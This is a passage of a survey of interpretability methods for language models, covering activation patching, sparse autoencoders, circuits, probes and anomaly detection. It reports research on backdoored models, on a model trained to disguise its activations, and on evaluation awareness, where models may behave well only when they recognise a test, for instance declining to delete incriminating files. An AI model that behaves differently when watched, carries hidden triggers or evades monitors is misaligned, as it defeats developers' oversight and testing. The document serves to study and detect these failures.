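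People often reuse the measured effect of one head when they describe how a whole circuit works. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether this is justified. Suppose head A feeds head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. In the simplest case, b = ma + c unless B is patched. If researchers patch only A, this equation still holds. If they patch only B, a stays at its normal value a₀. The product (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is therefore zero in both experiments, so a theory of the circuit could include any multiple of it and still fit all the data. Researchers would have to change both heads together to tell these theories apart.

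When researchers patch one component at a time, the number of possible theories they leave untested grows quickly with the number of components. If a theory can be any cubic polynomial in the components' outputs, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of the space of theories untested with two components and 71.4% with five. These figures assume idealised linear connections. In 185 runs on three real models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches always revealed some trace of an interaction between two components, but in 171 runs the interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched both.

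Kadu and colleagues also directly checked one connection in the indirect-object circuit, from an S-inhibition head to a name mover. They measured the effect of swapping the name mover's output before and after changing the S-inhibition head. In the median run, the effect differed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that the assumption is sound for this connection. Every other connection where the assumption matters would need the same check.

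### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers study features instead of whole attention heads. To find them, they use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that breaks activations into features. They collect a large number of activations from one place in the model. For each activation x, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

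x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f is usually much longer than x, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most feature strengths to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstructions worse.

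The autoencoder's training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. They can then test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature and observing the output. The features never reconstruct the original activation completely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the rest had no labels. Barez and colleagues also list several problems with the features themselves. For example, training the same autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features.

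Even an accurate feature may not persist through later layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, layers partly reverse what the previous layer has just added to the residual stream. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, far from the value near 0 expected by chance for vectors with thousands of dimensions. They suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. If so, a feature's activity at one layer is weak evidence that it affected the output.

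### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* links features across layers to show how a model produced one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method starts with a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the feed-forward layers' outputs from their inputs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then build a *replacement model* by substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers.

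The replacement model is only an approximation, so researchers adapt it to the prompt they are studying. They fix the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their values from the original model's run, and add an error term at each layer and position to correct the transcoder's errors. The adapted version reproduces the original output exactly, and its features now affect one another linearly, so the researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the output. They then remove the weakest links to produce the graph.

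Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had features for Texas leading to "Austin". They then replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, and its answer changed to "Sacramento". They needed this second step because the graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original through a different mechanism.

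The graph's error terms have no interpretation, and without them the largest replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The method also fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. For the hypothetical coding agent whose copying head picks up a volume identifier from a log, a graph might trace the identifier back to the log, but it wouldn't show why the head attended there instead of to the user's request, which is probably what the company most wants to know. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the method to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

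### Starting from an algorithm

The methods described so far find components first and then work out what they do. Causal abstraction instead starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for it in the network (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2025).

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two, then adds the third. To test this, they pick the part of the network that supposedly holds the intermediate sum. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace that part's activation with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the proposal is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. The part can be a single component or a pattern spread over many neurons.

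### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found self-repair when they disabled all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name. The eight most important of these are known as backup name movers. Before the name movers were disabled, four of the eight already resembled them, but one attended more to "John" and copied that name. Someone who judged the name movers only by disabling them would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

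Wang and colleagues guessed that the model had learned this self-repair from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. After they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's preferred token. Some feed-forward layers that normally lower that token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

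Researchers measure self-repair by comparing two effects. A head's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The *total effect* of disabling the head is the change in that logit once all later components have responded. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

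Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary training text, in models of several families and sizes. It was common in later layers but varied greatly from token to token, so researchers can't correct their results by a fixed factor. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that disabling the head improved the prediction. Some self-repair occurs without a backup component, because disabling a head often makes the residual stream smaller and the final rescaling step then amplifies what's left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

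McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produced it in the intact network or the ones that would have compensated if it were disabled. For a failure that has already happened, the answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. The backup heads did little in the original run, so they are a poor explanation of how the output came about. But an engineer who wants to stop the failure by disabling a component has to know about them.

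### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Even without self-repair, more than one circuit can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check every possible circuit in it. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. A circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

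These are toy networks, and it's unclear how far the result applies to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. This is encouraging, since language models do many things. But larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It isn't known which trend matters more in a language model, because nobody can count its circuits.

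*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a simple example to show that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour exactly, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because these two are the same size. But if researchers force A to be 1 when the input is 0, the real network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B outputs 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit containing both components.

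More varied interventions can therefore eliminate wrong explanations. In a large model, it is hard to know which interventions to try, since some redundant pathways may be active only in certain contexts. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. If the goal is only to predict or control the model, any circuit that allows this might be good enough. That seems reasonable for inputs like the ones tested, but two circuits that agree on those inputs can differ on others, and a failure that appears only in deployment may well involve inputs on which they differ.

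### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and looked for brain regions that responded. A standard analysis found some, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar test of interpretability methods on networks with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. It cites earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction all produced plausible explanations of such networks.

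The paper's own experiments use *probes*, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. Suppose a probe on the real model gets a certain score. The researchers train the same kind of probe on B random versions of the model and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the real one. The researchers used B = 100 to test whether probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on random versions.

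Random layers scramble the words of a review without destroying all the information in them, so a probe can still learn which patterns go with praise. Sentiment probes that do no better on BERT's trained layers than on random ones therefore don't show that BERT learned to work out sentiment at those layers. Probes for parts of speech did beat the random versions in BERT's middle layers, as did probes for the locations of places in the final layers of another model. The comparison takes little work and makes a claim that some layer computes a property much more convincing.

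### Finding a fact and editing it

If a model stores a fact in a particular component, that component should be a good place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues (2022) followed roughly this reasoning in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a form of activation patching to trace factual recall to feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, then edited facts by changing the weights there.

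Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether patching helps identify which layer to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For a large set of facts, they compared the size of the patching effect at a layer with how well an edit there worked. Once they knew which layer was being edited, the patching results added almost nothing to their ability to predict whether the edit would succeed. They could often change a fact by editing a layer far from the one where patching had located it. One likely reason is that an edit can override the stored fact somewhere else on the way to the output, without altering it.

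In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that the success of an edit depends on how the components are localised. They edited the components that look up a fact, instead of those that patching picked out by their effect on the output. These edits held up better when the question's format changed, and the model was slower to relearn the old information. However, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

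### What a successful result establishes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a component has a certain effect on the output. Once researchers specify the model, the inputs and the intervention, this effect has a single correct value that they can measure. The other is that the component is *the* location of the mechanism. Measuring the effect can't establish this, because other pathways may also be sufficient.

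A successful patching experiment supports the claim that a component mediates a particular output on the inputs tested, relative to a chosen baseline. For the name movers, the inputs are sentences from 15 templates, the baseline is the same sentences with three unrelated names, and the output is the model's preference for one name over the other. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't apply to behaviour outside the prompts used. For a deletion command, the equivalent claim would be that a particular head carried the volume's identifier into the command in one session, compared with an otherwise identical session about another volume.

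## Whether findings on test inputs hold on deployment inputs

A claim about one session extends to another only if the model processes both in the same way, and it can use different components for different inputs, even when a person would consider the task the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) lists findings that fail to generalise as one of the recurring problems in interpretability research. The severity of the problem depends on the method and on how much the new inputs differ from the old ones.

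### Average faithfulness and rare failures

Faithfulness is usually an average over many inputs, so a high score is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a circuit gives the same output as the model on 99.9% of test inputs, and the model has a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. In a million inputs, the circuit disagrees with the model 1,000 times and the failure occurs 10 times. All 10 failures could be among the 1,000 disagreements. The circuit would then explain none of them and still score 99.9%.

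Inputs that make a model fail are often unusual and may well activate components that do little the rest of the time. The circuit may therefore miss failures that it would almost always account for if the disagreements fell at random. The test set may also contain no failures. If one input in 100,000 causes a failure, a test set of 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including one, and it takes about 300,000 inputs to raise that chance to 95%. At the same rate, a product that handles ten million requests a day would produce about 100 failures daily.

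A circuit's worst cases are more informative than its average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the worst cases of three published circuits, including the one that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John task. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 prompts that supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit, making a million pairs. It measured the gap between the circuit's predictions and the model's by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

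The mean gap for the Mary and John circuit was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a romantic gift, like a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. Their test was harsher than the original because the replacement activations could come from sentences about a different place and object. Even so, a circuit for choosing a later year performed well on the same test. Its largest gap was 5.31, and its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

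uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples a claim about worst cases requires. With 31,236 independent samples, researchers can be 99.9% confident of a limit that the gap exceeds on no more than 0.1% of inputs. That is affordable, but 0.1% is a hundred times the rate of the invented failure, so every instance could still lie beyond the limit.

### Labels that depend on the dataset

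In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret single neurons from the sentences that activated them most in four collections of text. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs meant, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one collection would have found a convincing label. The researchers examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

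The pattern seen along a direction can change between datasets partly because each dataset occupied its own region of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore came from a different region for each dataset, and sentences close together in that space tend to be alike anyway. Randomly chosen directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish *global* concepts, which a direction tracks throughout the space, from *dataset-level* concepts, which it tracks only in the region where one dataset lies. They found evidence of both, but a researcher with a single dataset can't tell them apart.

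Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide cleaner units than neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on an autoencoder's features than on raw activations, using 113 classification tasks and the model Gemma 2 9B. For eight of the tasks, they also changed the test inputs, for example by translating them or altering names. On these changed inputs, plain logistic regression on the raw activations usually performed better than probes on the autoencoder's features.

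Kantamneni and colleagues scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One feature, labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase, so the label was accurate for English but broader than what the feature detected. They first suspected that the probes relied on irrelevant features, but removing those recovered only a little of the lost performance. They ran only eight tests, and they present the result as one piece of evidence about sparse autoencoders rather than as conclusive.

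### Circuits on changed prompts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest of the model, so it can change even when the prompts stay the same. They argue that these choices partly determine what task the circuit has to perform. For instance, if the replacement activations come from sentences with the same grammar, they already carry information about the grammar, and the circuit doesn't have to supply it. To test whether a circuit found on test inputs also works on deployment inputs, researchers therefore need to disable the rest of the model in the same way each time and vary only the prompts.

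Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the broadest experiment of this kind in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. The tasks were the Mary and John task, addition, *entity binding* (given a list of which object is in which box, name the object in box D) and *sequence completion* (continue a sequence that has appeared before). They found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three models, then tested it on other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

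| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the 86 one-way failures may be mild, since any shortfall beyond noise counts as a failure, but others are severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Faithfulness fell steadily as the positions got further apart. This is worrying for deployment, where the relevant item could be anywhere in a long session. However, sequence completion transferred every time, so some mechanisms do seem general.

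Testing a circuit on a broader dataset doesn't solve the problem, because a faithful circuit can be two mechanisms joined together. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding in one dataset, and the usual method returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found on each task separately were nearly useless on the other task, and almost all the connections in the combined circuit appeared in at least one of them. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This could suit deployment records, which aren't divided into tasks, but they have tried it only on tidy datasets.

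Rewording alone can change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small used different circuits for different sentence templates when matching verbs to their subjects. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within each group but almost none between groups. However, overlap is an imperfect guide to whether circuits transfer, because several circuits can fit the same behaviour. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, pairs of circuits that transferred both ways had about the same median overlap as pairs that transferred only one way.

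Results on more realistic text are encouraging. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) used a purpose-built dataset to identify a circuit that models rely on when they answer from a supplied passage instead of from memory. Disabling this circuit on three established question-answering datasets lowered accuracy much more than disabling a random circuit of the same kind. The circuit's components therefore matter on all three datasets, but they may not be enough by themselves to produce the answers. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes measuring how consistently a model uses one circuit across subtasks, as a guide to how well the model will generalise.

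### Probes in longer text

Context changes what an activation contains. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) fitted a probe on isolated words to study how a model combines a word's tokens, then applied the probe to running text. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.91 on running text, compared with 0.94 on isolated words. In later layers, where attention had brought in more of the preceding text, it performed much worse than a probe fitted on running text.

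After such a shift, the activations may still contain the information a probe needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did poorly on unfamiliar types of task, especially with long answers, but new probes trained on those tasks did well. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed, so the old probes were using the wrong direction in the activations. Aghzal and colleagues' web-agent probe also failed when the format changed.

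Google DeepMind ran into this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones. One cause is easy to see in a probe that averages its score over all tokens. If ten tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a 100-token prompt but 0.001 in a 100,000-token prompt. Their new design, MultiMax, has several scoring heads and takes the highest-scoring token for each:

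score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the processed activation at token j and vₕ is the direction that head h detects. The ten suspicious tokens now count as much in a long prompt as in a short one. This design improved results on long prompts without any long training examples, which would have made training more than ten times as expensive. Broad generalisation also required varied training data. Using the probe and passing its uncertain cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained difficult, and the new methods did little against attackers who adapt to the probe.

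A probe can sometimes keep working on new kinds of input without being adjusted. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a fixed probe for errors in which a model mixes up which item in its context belongs to which entity. When the vocabulary, the distracting text or the number of competing items changed, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, by an average of 0.100. When two of these changed at once, it still did better in five of the six.

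### Drift over a conversation

A direction can change its meaning within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. For a set of questions, they calculated:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

φ is the probe's score, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers to question q. A positive margin means the probe rates true answers as more factual, and a negative one means it has them backwards.

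The researchers first used a prompt in which a user announces that it is opposite day and two example questions receive false answers. The probe's margin between true and false answers turned negative, even for unrelated science questions. The probe may have learned only to recognise the answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers trained a new one on both normal and opposite-day prompts. The new probe had to find a direction that separated true from false in both.

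They then replayed two written conversations through the model. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an AI makes spiritual claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe kept working on general questions throughout, but the margin turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions.

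Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. When they had it play both sides of an argument about AI consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A clearly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. If they are right, the probe may have been tracking which answer suits the current role. That would make it a poor lie detector, because it would label false statements as true in the conversations where the model had begun to make them.

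Steering can go wrong in a similar way. In a separate experiment, adding the same direction to the activations had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation, so a correction developed on short prompts may backfire in long sessions. The drift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion one. If that trend continues, the largest models would drift most, but three sizes of one model are thin evidence. The experiments also covered only a small number of conversations and did not establish that the factuality direction causes the model's answers.

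### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Knowing a mechanism can help even when it doesn't operate on every input, because its absence is informative. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used known mechanisms to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on altered prompts. In the Mary and John task, the mechanism includes a variable for whether the right name comes first or second. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

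1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its activations that carries this variable.
2. Insert that part into several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check whether the outputs change as the variable says they should. If they do, predict that the answer to the new prompt is right.

When the researchers switched to names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. Counterfactual simulation distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence and 0.607 for an ordinary probe on the last token. Across five tasks with two alterations each, it was the best method in eight of the ten cases. Counterfactual simulation helped less where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On the original prompts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it did no better than the model's confidence.

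A finding can also predict behaviour without explaining it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined many models trained on bracket matching or on forming English questions. Certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar ones, even where causal tests suggested that these patterns worked against the rule. Such patterns are useful for choosing between models, but strengthening them could make a model less likely to follow the rule.

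### Mechanistic anomaly detection

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, also compares new inputs with verified ones, but doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the problem using a *trusted set* of inputs on which the model behaves normally. For each new input, a detector has to determine whether the output came from mechanisms that also operate on the trusted set or from a mechanism that doesn't, even if the output looks ordinary.

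An early version appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Its authors trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They summarised the model's internal state on each input as a list of probe scores x, one from each layer. From easy Alice questions, they calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists, then scored new inputs by their *Mahalanobis distance*:

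d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the distance from the average for trusted inputs, with more weight on directions in which those inputs vary little. A large distance suggests that the model is doing something different from what it does on trusted inputs.

This approach has had uneven results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on two models. On arithmetic, the best detectors had AUCs at or close to 1. On judging sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B had learned the faulty rule, but the best detector had an AUC of only 0.741 and the average one 0.528. Detection became harder on most tasks when they replaced the names Alice and Bob in the prompts with 32 different names, so the original detectors had probably been picking up the name rather than the change in reasoning.

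Keenan and colleagues avoid comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's own output ŷ as the right answer. The score is the average correlation:

score(x) = mean over trusted z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here ℓ is the loss and w the altered weights. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, the same changes should help or harm both, so a low score suggests that the new output depends on something the trusted examples don't use.

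The main tests of this method used *backdoors*, hidden rules planted in training that make a model misbehave when it meets a trigger. One language model insulted users whose biography implied that they were software engineers. The method detected this with an AUC of 0.982, while the best of four detectors based on activations reached 0.761. For another model, trained to disguise its activations, the scores were 1.000 and 0.910. The tests on image models used a measure on which 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best alternative. With 0.1%, it scored only 0.63.

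These language-model results are impressive, but the method needs many extra runs of the model, so Keenan and colleagues suggest reserving it for cases flagged by a detector that needs less computation. The method also requires a trusted set in which both the outputs and the mechanisms are sound, which is hard to check. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers need a reliable way to decide what counts as one mechanism. Sparse autoencoders identify active features, but the mechanisms are in the weights. Keenan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by altering the weights, but this doesn't separate the mechanisms from one another.

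False alarms are a serious practical obstacle. Keenan and colleagues mention, as one option, setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs trigger an alarm. If the hypothetical failure occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a million inputs would produce about 50,000 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but could miss some failures.

Backdoors are also a favourable test, because their makers deliberately add a mechanism that normal inputs don't use. Many deployment failures may involve no such mechanism. When the hypothetical copying head picks up the wrong storage volume from a log, it works the same way as in every trusted session. A detector might flag the unfamiliar log, but there would be no unusual mechanism to find. If the trusted set for a chatbot already contained unnoticed flattery, the detector would treat flattery as normal.

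## Failures stored in the model and triggered in deployment

Component analysis has its best chance of explaining deployment failures when they come from something the model learned in training. The disposition to misbehave was already in the weights during testing, so the developer could in principle have found it then. Deployment only supplied the trigger, which might be a kind of question the tests left out or the absence of any sign that the situation was a test.

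### Models that recognise tests

A model may act differently when it represents its situation as an evaluation, so a test can miss a failure. Researchers call this representation *evaluation awareness*. Sometimes the model writes that a scenario looks like a test. If only the activations indicate it, the awareness is *unverbalised*.

Developers often discuss this in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but over 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to situations that look real.

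The researchers looked for directions in the activations that represent being tested. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared how active each feature was in an early version of the model and in the final one. On the safety tests, some of the largest increases were in features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For the 100 scenarios, they measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about testing can't explain the increase.

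They found other directions by comparing pairs of prompts. One prompt described the model as "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and its partner described an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction v, which the researchers then suppressed at every token:

v = h(testing) − h(conversation)

h′ = h − c·v

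Here h is an activation, h′ is its altered value and c sets the strength of the change. If c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.

Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. The model never misbehaved when the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength, so the effect wasn't simply caused by disturbing the model. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed the testing direction. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the altered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, and the researchers acknowledge that they may simply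 have impaired it.

The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, but in a test about financial crimes misbehaviour stayed at zero. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones without suppression. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain only part of the newer model's better results. In an early version of Sonnet 4.5, the activity of the four features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Anthropic adds that the model needn't be scheming, since recognising a test could remind it of its ethical principles.

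Suppression lets a developer approximate deployment without knowing what a real trigger would look like. But the scenario is still artificial, and the model may detect this in ways the researchers haven't suppressed.

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, reports some evaluation awareness, mostly unverbalised, in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, with another 9.4% ambiguous. The rate of evaluation awareness was roughly 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding sessions. Suppressing the relevant directions in an early version of the model mainly made it more likely to assist misuse, and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that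 the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

More recent figures are higher but harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript. In 43% of them, it found internal evidence that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The complaint is fair, because the 43% would be relatively harmless if the model merely commented on the test, but serious if the model would have deleted someone's files without that awareness.

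### Natural language autoencoders

To find a direction by comparing prompts, researchers have to know which concept they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't require this. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) converts an activation into a written description and then converts the description back into an activation. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

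1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* reads z, without access to h, and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from.

Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely the more reward they earn, and a description earns more reward the smaller the error it leads to. The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

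FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

L does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from readable text. To check for a hidden code, they also paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. Each change reduced accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

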